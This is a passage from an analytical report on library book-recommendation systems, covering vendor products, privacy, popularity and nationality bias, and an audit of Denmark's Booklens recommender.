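In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed, one ranked by a value they held and the other by X. They picked out the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was about 90 per cent for caring, but 47 per cent, no better than chance, for avoiding upset or harm to others. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one value recognized their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed several.

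These results show that a written principle can change a ranking in a way people notice, but not that the new feed was better for anyone. The drop with several values also suggests that library patrons may be unable to tell whether a system that combines a dozen principles is following them.

A post can express "caring", but "the highest level of service" in ALA's code describes a library's conduct and means little as a score for a novel. A library would first have to write narrower principles, such as "this book presents a viewpoint that few others in the collection present". The model could then score each book once, from its description, without seeing any patron's data. But this particular score would put viewpoint into the formula, which a strict rule on intellectual freedom forbids.

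*PILOT* (2025), a system that lets people build their own social media feeds, gives the language model a smaller role. The model turns a user's written request into at most eight proposed filters or weights, and none takes effect until the user accepts it. The model also labels posts by topic but does not rank them. This design suits a library that wants to publish its rule, because staff can read a list of weights more easily than they can work out why a model ranked one book above another.

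### When a metric stops tracking its value

Stray and colleagues warn that most metrics are stand-ins for what people care about, and that their meaning changes once people use them to make decisions. In their example, a school uses test scores to decide which pupils advance, so teachers start teaching to the test. This effect is often called Goodhart's law.

This could happen with u in the library's formula. Suppose the library counts a book as unexpected if it is not among the most borrowed titles. The large-print edition of A has its own catalogue record and few loans, so its u is 0.9. With a relevance of 0.88, it scores 1.67 at λ = 1 and easily beats D, although a reader who knows A will not be surprised by it. If one record in a thousand has a fault like this, a collection of 50,000 titles contains 50 of them, enough to fill five pages of ten. These faults would hardly matter in a random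 sample of books, but a system that selects the highest scores will select the faulty records too.

Reserved places have a similar weakness. If "little-borrowed" means fewer than five loans, every new book qualifies in its first week, and heavily advertised new releases could fill the places meant for neglected books. The system will also choose the qualifying title that reduces relevance the least, which will often be the one most like the bestsellers.

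High scores on a diversity measure need the same caution. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a news recommender that samples articles to match chosen diversity targets. The recommender achieved top scores on almost all the RADio metrics, which shows that a designer can control what the metrics measure, but not that readers understand politics any better. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that an organization may keep a metric only for show, which they call "ethics-washing", and that outsiders may learn to exploit a metric to promote their own material. For example, a publisher that knew the library's definition of "little-borrowed" could issue new editions of its books so that they qualify.

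A library can reduce these risks by checking the results against evidence that the system does not optimize. If it ranks by a formula for surprise, it could ask a small sample of patrons each month whether they already knew the recommended books. Stray and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for models that predict survey answers, whose predictions can drift from what people actually say. The library should keep the patrons' answers out of the ranking formula, or the system will optimize them too.

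## Recommendation and discovery systems that libraries use

Few libraries write their own ranking rules. Most get recommendations from a company, through a separate subscription or as part of the catalogue software, and the company has already chosen the data and the formula. Some products match books by descriptions that people wrote, some count loans or clicks, and some of the newest use language models.

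### Descriptions written by people

NoveList, the book database that Duncan Smith co-founded, belongs to EBSCO, a large supplier of library databases and software. NoveList's staff label books with appeal terms for qualities such as pace, tone and writing style, so a reader who liked one fast-paced, chilling novel can look for others with the same labels. The British website Whichbook lets visitors search by mood instead. They move sliders between pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad or safe and disturbing, and the site finds books that its team of readers has placed at similar points. A horror reader could ask for something disturbing and unpredictable without naming a book she has read.

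The New York Public Library added Bookish, a commercial recommendation system, to its online catalogue in 2014. According to infoDOCKET's *New York Public Library Adds Book Recommendations Powered by Bookish/Zola Books* (2014), the software compared books on dozens of attributes and did not use data on what other readers were checking out. Patrons who clicked on a title saw related ones. The library had considered both building and licensing a system, and it chose Bookish partly for the number of titles it covered.

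These systems can suggest only books that somebody has described. The describers' judgement also affects every list. A reader who thinks *Dawn* is hopeful will not find it by looking for hopeful books on Whichbook if the team has placed it near "bleak".

### Loans, clicks and private bookshelves

Ex Libris sells bX, a recommender for scholarly articles. It learns from the logs of link resolvers, the software that takes a reader from a citation to a copy her library can provide. If many researchers open the same two articles in one session, bX suggests the second to someone who is reading the first. It pools logs from many institutions, so a small college benefits from patterns it could not detect in its own data. The drawback is that usage records leave the libraries that contribute them.

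*Recommendations engines let your users reading habits do the talking*, from the Swedish company Axiell, describes Trend, which suggests titles that other patrons of the same library have borrowed. Trend shows only titles the library has in stock.

LibraryThing for Libraries is an add-on, sold to libraries, that draws on the catalogues, ratings and tags that members of the website LibraryThing create for their own books. *Readers who borrowed this also borrowed* (Sen, Wakeling and colleagues, 2012) explains that a script in the library's catalogue page sends LibraryThing the ISBN of the book on the screen and displays what LibraryThing returns. The library need not supply loan records, although LibraryThing learns that somebody has opened that page. LibraryThing's collection overlapped with those of university libraries by only about 50 per cent, so many academic titles had no suggestions.

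Such features were rare when Sen and colleagues surveyed the online catalogues of 118 British universities and 211 local councils in 2011. They searched each catalogue for "accountancy" and "Dickens" and opened the first five results. Thirteen universities and four councils offered recommendations. Eight of the thirteen universities used a product that listed recently added items related to the search. Only five of the 329 catalogues definitely used collaborative filtering, and none explained in detail how it worked. Sen and colleagues suggest that many libraries were tied to contracts for older software or lacked staff who could build their own.

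### Borrowing suggestions at Huddersfield

The University of Huddersfield, in northern England, built its own recommender. From 2005 its catalogue suggested titles based on past loans, according to the library's statement in *Huddersfield University makes its library usage data freely available* (2008). When a user opened a book's record, the system found everyone who had borrowed that book and counted the other titles in their full loan histories. It showed the three most common, with an option to see more. When Dempsey tried the new feature in *A catalog with service*, some titles had no suggestions.

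A plain count of shared borrowers favours books that are popular with everyone. Suppose 40 students have borrowed a history of railways, and 24 of them have also borrowed a guide to essay writing and 10 a history of canals. The guide ranks first. But if half of all students borrow the guide, railway readers are only slightly more likely than students in general to borrow it (60 per cent against 50). If 1 per cent of all students borrow the canal book, railway readers are 25 times as likely to borrow it. Three general study guides would be enough to keep the canal book off the first screen. BibTip's chance test is designed to remove pairings that are due to coincidence, like that of the railway book and the essay guide.

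Sen and colleagues report that borrowing at Huddersfield increased significantly after the suggestions appeared. They cite a 2009 blog post by Dave Pattern, who developed the feature, but give no figure for the increase and warn that its precise cause needs further analysis.

Comparing loans before and after a change cannot separate its effect from everything else that happened at the same time. Suppose a university lends 200,000 books one year, introduces suggestions, and lends 220,000 the next. If student numbers grew by 6 per cent, loans would have reached 212,000 anyway. The remaining 8,000 might come from the suggestions, from new courses or from some other improvement to the catalogue. Huddersfield was also using its loan data to show students their borrowing histories and to decide which books to stock, and both could affect borrowing.

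A better test would show suggestions to a random half of the library's users and compare how much the two halves borrow. Randomly choosing half of the titles to suggest would be less reliable, because if a student borrowed a suggested book in place of another one, comparing titles would show a gain even though the library lent no more books.

Huddersfield's experience therefore shows that a library can run such a service for years with its own staff and data, and that borrowing did not fall. The evidence that recommendations make students borrow more is only suggestive. A higher total would not mean that students read more widely, because a system that ranks books by the number of shared borrowers could mostly increase loans of popular books. To find out, the library would also have to track how many different titles it lends and what share of loans goes to rarely borrowed books.

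### What the university gave away

In December 2008, Huddersfield published much of its loan data for anyone to use. The release covered more than 80,000 titles and drew on just under 3 million loans over 13 years, according to the announcement quoted in Arcadia Project's *Free book usage data* (2008). The announcement challenged every other library in the world to do the same, and argued that the release did not breach privacy because the data was "thoroughly aggregated and anonymised".

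For each pair of books, University of Huddersfield's *Circulation and Recommendation Data* gives the counts behind the suggestion, which show how often people borrowed the suggested title before, after or at the same time as the other one. The order of borrowing could help a researcher study the effect of the suggestions. If readers of a railway book borrowed a canal book afterwards much more often once the catalogue started suggesting it, the suggestion might be responsible. But a lecturer who put the two books on a reading list in that order would produce the same pattern.

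Publishing counts by title protects students better than publishing each person's loans, but the library still had to keep 13 years of linked loan histories to produce the counts.

### A Siberian medical library

Zubchuk, Arhipkin and colleagues (2022) later published individual people's loan records in *Lib-SibGMU*. The 153,364 records come from the library of Siberian State Medical University in Russia and cover 7,149 users and 2,664 books between September 2013 and December 2021. The researchers knew of no earlier public data set of library loans, although Huddersfield had published its aggregated figures fourteen years before.

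Their best recommender works from titles:

1. It joins the titles of all the books a person has borrowed into a single line of text.
2. A language tool called fastText turns that line into a list of numbers, so that people who borrowed books with similar titles get similar numbers.
3. The system finds the people whose numbers are closest and recommends what they borrowed.

The researchers then tested how often ten suggestions included a particular book that the user had borrowed. This method succeeded in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for a neural network and 17 per cent for the better of two matrix factorization models. Titles help partly because they connect different editions of a textbook. The 14 per cent of books with more than one edition accounted for 36 per cent of the recorded activity.

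The result probably overstates how much the system would help readers. The researchers trained fastText on "all the available circulation history", which may have included the loans they used for the test. Students also borrowed the same books repeatedly, mostly in the last month of a semester, while preparing for exams. A system that recommends the standard anatomy textbook before exams will often be right, but the student would have borrowed it anyway. Zubchuk and colleagues also point out that matching titles works less well for fiction, because novels with similar titles, such as *Lord of the Flies* and *The Lord of the Rings*, can have little in common.

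They say a university library's recommender should suggest relevant additional books to patrons and librarians, and they measure its success by "more books lent". They explain that libraries have been losing users to the internet, and that funders judge libraries by whether they win those users back. Public librarians have argued over this circulation standard since the 1980s, and here it is part of a recommender's stated purpose.

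The data set also raises a privacy problem that Huddersfield's avoided. It replaces names with encrypted identifiers but keeps each person's loans together, with dates, year of birth and reader category. Someone might therefore be able to identify borrowers the way Narayanan and Shmatikov identified Netflix subscribers.

A newer study of university library loans, summarized by its publisher Inderscience (2026), proposes a recommender that adapts as students' learning needs change. According to the study, most academic books are borrowed only a handful of times a year, more because of the lack of a sophisticated recommender than because of library logistics.

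### Libby's Inspire Me

OverDrive supplies e-books and audiobooks to more than 87,000 libraries and schools, and many patrons borrow them through its app, Libby. In *Libby's New Discovery Tool Helps Patrons Explore Their Library's Digital Collection* (August 2025), OverDrive announced a recommender that uses a language model.

To use Inspire Me in the Libby app, a patron first chooses fiction, non-fiction or one of her tags for saved titles, and then an age group. She picks a quality like "cozy" or "mythic" and sees several short prompts, such as one about magical creatures emerging from historical shadows. When she taps one, Libby searches her library's digital collection and returns five titles, each with a sentence or two on how it fits the prompt. Mary Phillips of the Carnegie Library of Pittsburgh explains in eiNetwork's *Inspire Me with AI recommendations, or, Libby’s gone grey?* that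 the prompts come from Libby's existing book data, which the company behind the app passes through a language model. The system is therefore mostly content-based recommendation, with prompts in place of search terms.

Inspire Me needs reading history only if the patron starts from a tag. It then sends the model a random selection of her saved titles, with no other details about her or her device, according to Libby's policy as reported in Engadget's *Libby is adding an AI book recommendation feature*. OverDrive's *Harnessing AI Responsibly* says more generally that the company will not share personally identifying information with outside AI systems. OverDrive itself still knows what patrons borrow through Libby. Since 2024 the app has let them opt out of non-essential data collection, such as records of which features they use, according to Schirrmacher's *OverDrive and Libby Privacy Policy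 Update* (2024), written for users at Boise State University.

OverDrive's stated goals for Inspire Me are unusually close to those of a librarian who wants people to read neglected books. *Introducing “Inspire Me”!* lists delighting readers, drawing attention to "under-circulated titles" that the library already owns, and easing demand for the most popular books. In the launch statement, an OverDrive vice-president also describes the purpose as "stronger engagement and circulation". In Publishers Weekly's *Going into Digipalooza, what updates are central for OverDrive?* (2025), an executive said the company wanted to help libraries get the best return on their investment. These goals are compatible as long as patrons borrow books that would otherwise sit unused.

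The only ranking rule that OverDrive announced at launch concerns availability. According to the launch statement, Inspire Me "prioritizes" titles a patron can borrow immediately, which suggests that availability is a weight in the ranking. But the step-by-step description promises five titles that are ready to borrow, which would make availability a constraint. Either version works against popularity bias, because a novel with a six-month waiting list is replaced by another title, and neither requires data about readers. But available books aren't necessarily neglected ones. A library that bought 50 licences for the bestseller of three years ago may have 45 of them free, and the rule favours that book as much as one that nobody has ever opened.

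OverDrive calls Inspire Me optional, and nobody has to use it. Phillips found that patrons could scroll past it to the usual menu but that there was "no way to turn off or opt out". OverDrive's launch posts do not mention a way for libraries to turn it off.

Readers can control whether Libby shows them books made with AI. OverDrive, which makes Libby, was preparing these settings when its new chief executive, Marc DeBevoise, spoke to Lowpass. Delaware Libraries' *Libby App* explains that patrons can set preferences for AI contributions to text, audio, graphics and translation. If a patron rejects AI narrators, audiobooks that use them disappear from her search results and the library's lists. The filter depends on publishers to report how they made a book, so titles whose AI use is unknown remain a problem.

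### Research assistants in academic libraries

The Research Assistants in Primo and Summon take a typed question and return an overview with five sources. ProQuest, which Clarivate owns along with Ex Libris, has also added a Research Assistant to Ebook Central, its academic e-book platform.

Librarians can disable the Ebook Central assistant for their whole site, as a ProQuest administrator confirmed in *Remove AI* on the company's ideas forum. Patrons have less control over it. In *Allow individual users to disable 'Research Assistant'* on the same forum, a patron complained that the assistant opens by itself when someone first searches within a book, and said this had led them to look for the same books elsewhere.

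In *granular AI client settings*, a post on ProQuest's ideas forum, a librarian described a professor who did not want students to use the assistant on a book he had assigned. The library could only switch it off for everybody and every book. ProQuest replied that it was reviewing the idea of more granular settings. Publishers and authors, unlike the library that pays for the platform, can withdraw their own content from the assistant.

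### How the three types compare with library requirements

The table sets the systems against requirements from the librarians' codes and from the tradition of chance discovery.

| Requirement | Descriptions | Loans and clicks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data about readers | Needs none to match one book with another | Huddersfield needs linked loan histories | Inspire Me needs saved titles only if a patron starts from a tag |
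| Data stay in the library | An outside host learns which title is on the screen | Huddersfield keeps histories in-house; bX pools logs | The model receives a question, a prompt or saved titles |
| No topic or viewpoint disappears | Depends on how staff describe books | Books with few readers rank low, whatever their view | Safety filters blocked some topics in Summon |
| Room for neglected books | Yes, once somebody has described them | Poor at Huddersfield, which ranks by shared borrowers | A stated goal of Inspire Me; rule not disclosed at launch |
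| Reasons a patron can follow | Shared qualities, such as tone | "People who borrowed this also borrowed" | Inspire Me describes how each book fits the prompt |
| A known objective | Similarity between books | Number of shared borrowers at Huddersfield | Fit and availability in Inspire Me; exact ranking not disclosed at launch |
| The library can switch it off | New York licensed Bookish as a separate service | Yes at Huddersfield, which wrote the software | Yes for a whole site in Ebook Central; no switch announced for Inspire Me |

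Recommendations based on book descriptions are the best at protecting privacy and bringing neglected books to readers' attention, though they take staff time. A language model can save some of that time by writing descriptions or prompts, which is partly how Inspire Me works, but it also adds a supplier whose filters and ranking the library may be unable to inspect.

### Who sets the objective

A library decides whether to subscribe to a system and how to use the settings the vendor chooses to offer. How much the vendor's control over the settings matters depends on how easily the library could switch to another system.

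Academic libraries cannot easily change their discovery system. According to Marshall Breeding's *Library Systems Report 2026* (Library Technology Guides, 2026), they almost always get it bundled with the core system that manages their collections. The most common core system is Alma, from Ex Libris, which had 2,835 installations in 2025. Its main competitors were WorldShare, from the non-profit OCLC, with 817, and the open-source FOLIO, with 343 through EBSCO and 41 through a smaller company. Alma accounts for about 70 per cent of these installations. A university that dislikes how Primo, the Ex Libris discovery system, ranks articles may have to replace the software that runs its whole library.

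Libraries often keep such software for decades. A consortium of 86 libraries in Georgia chose FOLIO in 2023 to replace Alma, but it did not make the move planned for December 2025 and will stay with Alma. In March 2026, Clarivate announced that a university in Chile, which had left Alma for FOLIO in 2022, was returning to Alma.

Public libraries have more choice, because many still buy their discovery software separately. BiblioCommons, one of the main suppliers, belongs to Constellation Software, which also owns SirsiDynix and several other library technology companies. Constellation usually lets its companies operate independently, so their products don't necessarily rank results by the same rule. Bundling is spreading among public libraries too. New sales of Clarivate's Polaris system usually include its Vega discovery software, which 165 libraries selected in the latest year.

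Aspen Discovery is an open-source product for public libraries, so anyone can read its code and change how it ranks results. One support company alone serves 792 libraries that use it. Most of these libraries pay a company to host and maintain the software, however, so changing the ranking still requires money or programmers. Ithaka S+R's *US Library Survey 2025* found that academic library leaders cite a lack of money more often than any other shortage.

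Buying together may be a more realistic way to influence a vendor. In Denmark, a single system serves all 2,428 public and school libraries, and Systematic won a tender in 2025 to supply the next version. In the Netherlands, OCLC has agreed to provide a unified system for 102 libraries. A buyer of that size could require a published ranking rule, a minimum share for little-borrowed books or an off switch as a condition of the contract, whereas a small town library can only request them.

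The vendors sell to libraries, so their interests differ from a bookseller's. Libraries need good usage figures to defend their budgets, so a vendor that wants to keep them as customers has reason to raise circulation. This could lead the vendor to design its recommender for engagement, even though neither the vendor nor the library earns anything from advertising.

### How librarians received the AI features

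Vendors added AI quickly in 2025 and 2026. EBSCO introduced natural language search, though Breeding considers its approach more restrained than Clarivate's. BiblioCommons worked with some partner libraries to explore conversational book suggestions and review summaries. Axiell launched an AI search and chat service at the public libraries of Nacka, Sweden. Breeding finds that many libraries remain sceptical of AI in patron services and want proof that it is reliable.

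Some reactions to Inspire Me were furious. "Smoke is pouring out of my ears," the librarian Rachel Storm wrote on Bluesky, in a post that Engadget quoted. Phillips was milder, telling colleagues that the feature "isn't completely awful". She liked being able to start from her own tags, but wished that OverDrive had first improved Libby's basic search, which could not find results matching either of two terms. Posts like these show some librarians' objections, but not how many agreed or what patrons thought.

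University libraries approach their vendors differently. Stony Brook University Libraries (2025) trust their established suppliers not to put the community at risk, and preview new AI tools "wherever possible". The *AI Position Statement* of Illinois State University's Milner Library commits the library to evaluating optional tools before offering them, but says there may be delays if a vendor adds one without notice. ALA supports libraries that refuse or remove an AI feature, but that support is of little use to a library whose vendor provides no way to turn the feature off. ALA's *Content Controls and Access Guidelines for Vendors* therefore tell libraries to ask whether they can turn off unwanted features before they choose a platform.

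In American Libraries (2026), Elizabeth Szkirpan, a librarian at Harvard Business School, proposes five questions for libraries to ask vendors about AI tools: what content the tool was trained on, what it offers that free tools do not, how it protects privacy and intellectual property, what people need to know before using it, and what the company's long-term AI strategy is. She worries that vendors will build AI into their products without letting libraries decline it, and then charge more. Her questions would help a library avoid a poor or intrusive tool, but none of them covers the tool's ranking criteria.

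## What audits of library recommenders have found

A library can examine the lists a recommender produces even when the vendor keeps the ranking rule secret, and ALA's guidance asks staff to do so regularly. Researchers have rarely done this for a system that library patrons use. In March 2026, Daniil, Mollerup and Hollink published an audit of Booklens, the item-to-item recommender of the Danish public libraries. Daniil's thesis describes it as the first such study of a working library recommender. DBC Digital, which built Booklens and belongs to Denmark's association of local governments, hosted Daniil for a long research visit. The researchers could vary the system's settings as well as examine its output.

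### How Booklens builds a list

When a patron opens a book's page on bibliotek.dk, the general website of the public libraries, Booklens shows up to ten other titles in a banner headed "Reminds of". It links books using five data sources.

| Source | What links two books | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | The same person borrowed both | The loans are 8 to 20 years old |
| Clicks on bibliotek.dk | Someone clicked on both in one session | Sessions only, no user data |
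| Clicks on municipal library sites | Someone clicked on both in one session | Sessions only, from a daily sample |
| Mood tags | Experts gave both the same tags, such as "humorous" | A few thousand titles, mainly Danish fiction |
| Creator | The same author or other creator | No links between different authors |

For each of its five sources, Booklens counts the features that two books share and keeps matches of the same type, language and audience. It removes books without a cover image, merges the candidates and orders them by a fixed weight for each source. It then allows at most two books per author and shows the first ten. The system rebuilds its data every week.

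DBC has no access to newer loans, so a novel from the past eight years gets no links from borrowing and depends mostly on clicks. The system has almost no data on a book with few clicks and no mood tags, so it has little basis for recommending rarely used books. Noise added to protect privacy also hides these books first. Counting shared users also favours widely read books, as it did at Huddersfield.

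### What 10,000 starting books led to

The researchers measured a book's popularity by its search clicks on bibliotek.dk between February 2015 and March 2025. About 1.8 million books received at least one click. The average was 18.5 clicks, but half of the books had three or fewer, and more than 30 per cent had only one. They drew 10,000 of these books at random and asked Booklens for recommendations based on each one.

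The starting books averaged about 18 clicks and the recommended books 301. More popular starting books tended to have more popular recommendations, but the correlation was only 0.23, so obscure books often led to well-known ones too. Booklens had no list of recommendations for many starting books. These averaged 3 clicks, while those with a list averaged 36. Given the overall average of 18, this implies that about 54 per cent of the sample had no list.

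The researchers then followed the first suggestion on each list to a new list, and repeated this for 15 rounds. The popularity of the suggested books jumped in the early rounds and later settled near its first-round level. By the end, 96 per cent of the books had more clicks than the median book on the site. The number of different books stopped growing at about twice the number of starting books. The test followed existing links, so it does not show how patrons' clicks would change those links at the next weekly update.

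### What a popularity lift of 62 means

The audit also reports a "popularity lift" of 62. Daniil's chapter on Booklens defines this as the average difference in popularity between a starting book and its recommendations, which would make it 62 clicks. But the starting books with recommendation lists averaged 36 clicks and their recommendations averaged 301, so the difference should be about 265.

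The measure normally has no unit. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2020), in *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation*, define it as

lift = (popularity of recommendations − popularity of profile) / popularity of profile

where the profile is the set of items a user has already rated. An earlier chapter of Daniil's thesis also uses a relative difference. Three invented starting books show how this could produce a number like 62.

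| Clicks on starting book | Clicks on each recommended book | Difference | Difference divided by starting clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 198 | 99 |
| 10 | 300 | 290 | 29 |
| 96 | 400 | 304 | 3.2 |
| **Average: 36** | **300** | **264** | **43.7** |

The 62 is almost certainly an average of ratios, like the 43.7 in the last column. It would mean that recommended books had, on average, about 63 times as many clicks as the book that led to them. A lift of 62 per cent is implausible because the average clicks are close to those in the audit, which imply an increase of more than 700 per cent.

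An average of ratios depends heavily on the least popular books. If the first book in the example had one click instead of two, the lift would rise from 44 to 77. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a similar problem at the other extreme, where adding a single very popular item makes the average jump, and compares the logarithms of popularity instead. In the example, that method gives a typical increase of 23 times, or 29 times if the first book had only one click. Booklens leads to much more popular books under either method, but the figure of 62 depends on averaging the ratios.

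None of these measures shows how many different books are recommended. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) measure this separately in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, using metrics such as coverage, the share of the collection that appears in at least one person's list. If a library recommended the same ten obscure books to every patron, average popularity would be low, but so would coverage.

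### Authors from outside Denmark

To find out whose books gained and lost, the researchers matched authors' names with VIAF, an international database that combines libraries' author records. They identified the author's nationality for 60 per cent of the books.

| Author's nationality | Change in share between starting books and recommendations | Starting books without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom of Denmark | +116% | 39% |
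| Norway or Sweden | +2% | 50% |
| US, UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand | −28% | 53% |
| Any other country | −44% | 68% |

If authors in the last group wrote 25 of every 100 starting books, a fall of 44 per cent would leave them with 14 of every 100 recommendations. Daniil's summary puts the loss at up to 40 per cent, slightly less than the figure for the default settings. The measure counts how often a group's books appear but not where they appear in the list, so it covers only part of exposure.

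The 68 per cent refers to books for which Booklens could not build a list, though these books can still appear on other books' lists. Over the 15 rounds, the share of recommendations going to authors from the English-speaking countries recovered to almost a third, while the share going to the remaining group, which covers more than 100 nationalities, fell further.

Booklens receives no information about nationality, but it favours books with many clicks, and Danish patrons click less often on books by authors from the last group. As with political viewpoint, leaving nationality out of the inputs does not prevent this kind of bias.

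### Which settings helped

The researchers also varied Booklens's settings and compared the median results. The most effective change was to stop requiring a cover image, a rule that presumably exists to make the banner look better. Dropping it had a larger effect on whose books appeared than changing any of the weights. The average popularity of recommended books fell from 312 clicks to 192, and the loss for authors from other countries shrank from 42.5 to 37 per cent.

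Giving priority to the mood tags reduced the average popularity of recommendations from 260 clicks to 212, while giving priority to loans or to bibliotek.dk clicks raised it to just over 280. Using the tags did not help authors from other countries, because the tags mainly describe Danish fiction. A library that wants to use tags to widen its recommendations would first have to tag more of its collection.

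Lists of 100 books gave a slightly larger share to authors from other countries than lists of ten did, though few patrons will read that far. Skipping the ten closest matches raised average popularity from 242 clicks to 258, although it might be expected to reach less obvious books. Popularity bias and nationality bias both persisted under every combination of settings.

### The collection, the clicks or the readers' wishes

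All these results come from comparing recommendations with a random sample of the books on the site. That baseline suits a library that thinks every part of its collection deserves a chance, but it gives a manual with one click in ten years the same weight as a novel with thousands.

Comparing the lists with what patrons use gives a different result. Suppose a library has two books, one with 9 clicks and one with 1. The average book has 5 clicks. A recommender that showed each book in proportion to its clicks would show the first one nine times out of ten, so its average recommendation would have 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 clicks. For a collection with an average of m clicks and a standard deviation of s, the same calculation is

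average popularity when exposure follows clicks = (m² + s²)/m

On bibliotek.dk, m is 18.5 and s is 96.8, which gives about 525 clicks. Booklens's recommendations averaged 301, so by this standard Booklens gives popular books less than their share. The comparison is rough, because a few very popular books account for much of the 525. The audit also weighted every starting book equally, but patrons open the pages of popular books more often, and those pages recommend somewhat more popular books. Weighting the pages by visits would give a better answer.

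The result for nationality changes in the same way. Authors from other countries wrote a little over a quarter of the sampled books but received 12 per cent of the clicks. After losing 44 per cent of their share, they would still have about 15 per cent of the recommendations, slightly more than their share of clicks.

Patrons' clicks follow searches for what they already know, so they are not a neutral record of demand. A library that judges fairness by clicks accepts any imbalance in them.

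Readers' actual preferences would be a better standard, but they are harder to observe. Schirmer and colleagues propose comparing the popularity of each user's recommendations with the popularity of their earlier choices, so that readers get bestsellers or obscure books according to their taste. Abdollahpouri and colleagues divided the users of two film data sets into ten groups by their taste for popular films. Every algorithm they tested gave the group with the most obscure tastes a larger popularity lift than the group with the most mainstream tastes. Daniil and Kalra (2025), in *Reading between the lines*, likewise found that readers with niche interests received less personalized book recommendations.

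Booklens keeps no profile of the patron, so an auditor cannot make this comparison. The only evidence of what she wants is the page she has opened, and someone looking at an obscure book may be glad to see a famous one. Even a record of her past choices would be an imperfect guide.

Danish libraries have another reason for their recommendations to differ from the make-up of their collections. Part of their mission is to pass on Danish cultural heritage, and Daniil accepts that this may justify giving Danish authors more prominence. But recommending books based on clicks serves that mission poorly. Booklens had no recommendation list for 39 per cent of the Danish starting books, and the Danish books it recommends most are probably those that need the least help. A library that wanted to promote Danish literature could set a target share of recommendations for Danish books and reserve some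 of those places for neglected titles.

### American authors on Book-Crossing

An earlier study, *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (Daniil, Cuper and colleagues, 2022), found a similar link between popularity and nationality in public data. It combined ratings from Book-Crossing, a website whose members leave books around the world for others to find, with the writers' citizenship from Wikidata, a public database.

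Filters taken from an earlier study removed books with fewer than five ratings and users who had rated fewer than five books or more than 200. This cut the data from about a million ratings to 86,000 and raised American authors' share of the ratings from 55 to 74 per cent, although only 20 per cent of the website's users are in the United States.

The researchers then trained nine collaborative filtering algorithms and had each recommend ten books to every user. Six recommended a higher share of American authors than users had in their profiles, and the same six recommended more popular books. Two of them gave users a high share of American books regardless of what they had read.

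Daniil and Hollink report that American authors made up as much as 80 per cent of recommendations, about six percentage points more than their share of the filtered ratings. Filtering had already raised their share by 19 points. Part of that 19-point rise may come from missing data, since the researchers could not trace the author's citizenship for more than a third of the books before filtering, compared with less than a tenth afterwards. Even so, a library that removes rarely borrowed books before training a recommender may lose more of its foreign authors through that step than through the algorithm.

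### How software settings change the result

The three algorithms that did not favour American authors all used matrix factorization. This may not be enough reason for a library to choose that kind of algorithm, because later experiments in Daniil's thesis suggest that the result could depend on the software. These experiments used two free packages, Cornac and LensKit, on a similar selection of Book-Crossing ratings.

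| Method | Setting or package | Popularity lift |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | One similar user must have rated the book | −18% |
| Similar users | Two similar users must have rated the book | +67% |
| Matrix factorization | Cornac | −40% |
| Matrix factorization | LensKit | +47% |

The first two rows differ only in the minimum number of ratings from similar users. Suppose one person with tastes like the horror reader's has given an obscure novel 10 out of 10, and no other similar user has rated it. If one rating is enough, the system predicts a 10 for her and puts the novel at the top of her list. If the system requires two, the novel drops off the list and better-known books take its place. The stricter version predicted ratings more accurately, so a designer who tuned the system for accuracy would have chosen the version with more popularity bias. LensKit lets its users change this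 minimum, while Cornac fixes it at one.

Both matrix factorization results include adjustments for generous raters and well-liked books. Without these adjustments, LensKit's lift fell to −59 per cent. The same method can therefore appear to favour popular books or avoid them, depending on the package and whether the adjustments are included.

The ratings also affect whether a recommender favours popular books. Daniil kept the record of who had rated which book but replaced the ratings with invented ones. In one version, everyone rated popular books low. The similar-users method then avoided popular books if it considered only people with similar tastes, but favoured them if it also counted people with opposite tastes, because it treated a dislike from someone with opposite tastes as a recommendation.

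The way researchers test a system can also determine the result. Daniil repeated three studies of popularity bias, in films, music and books, that had reached different conclusions, and found that their test methods explained much of the disagreement. One method, for example, ranks only items that the user has already rated but that the researchers have hidden from the system, so it cannot show which books the system would pick from the rest of the collection.

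A vendor's claim that its algorithm has no popularity bias therefore means little unless the vendor discloses the data, settings and test behind it. The Booklens audit avoids some of these difficulties because it examined the lists of a working system, though its results still varied with the rule about covers.

### Forty papers on biased book recommendations

Daniil's survey of computer science research on bias in book recommendation found 40 papers. Of these, 26 studied statistical patterns such as popularity bias, and 14 studied bias related to social characteristics such as gender, age or nationality. All the data sets came from Amazon, Book-Crossing or Goodreads, a social network for readers that Amazon owns.

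In 27 of the papers, researchers proposed ways to reduce bias, but a library would struggle to choose between them. Researchers who used the same data often measured bias differently. When they compared active readers with others, some defined "active" as the top 5 per cent of users, some as the top 20 per cent and some as everyone above the median. Four in ten papers had no public code. Many researchers treated books as just another test case alongside films or music, and some put their results for books in an appendix.

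The survey also shows that popularity does not always disadvantage the same groups. In one of the six papers that examined authors' gender, Michael Ekstrand and Daniel Kluver found that women were less underrepresented in readers' ratings than among the books, especially among popular books. They also found that simple re-ranking could bring the recommendations close to an even split between men and women with little loss of accuracy. Only one paper, Daniil's own study of Book-Crossing, examined authors' nationality.

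### The DiBiLi dashboard

Few libraries could repeat the Danish audit without help, since it required access to the system's settings and a way to match over a million books with author records. CWI is developing a bias dashboard that should make such checks easier, in a project called DiBiLi (Diagnosing Bias in Library Recommender Systems). CWI's partners are the software company Bookarang, the developer Simon Dirks and the Dutch national library. The SIDN Fund and Topsector ICT gave the project €123,900.

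CWI's announcement describes what the dashboard will do but gives no release date or results and does not specify which baseline the dashboard will use. Booklens's lists look heavily biased compared with the collection but much less biased compared with patrons' clicks, so librarians would need to see both comparisons before deciding whether to change a system.

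## Whether the codes can govern recommenders outside libraries

A library can judge its recommender against a collection that its staff selected. YouTube and X have no such collection, because almost anyone can post on them. Both also sell advertising alongside the posts. Anyone who wants commercial systems to follow the librarians' codes has to explain which clauses still make sense under those conditions.

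### Four roles for a search engine

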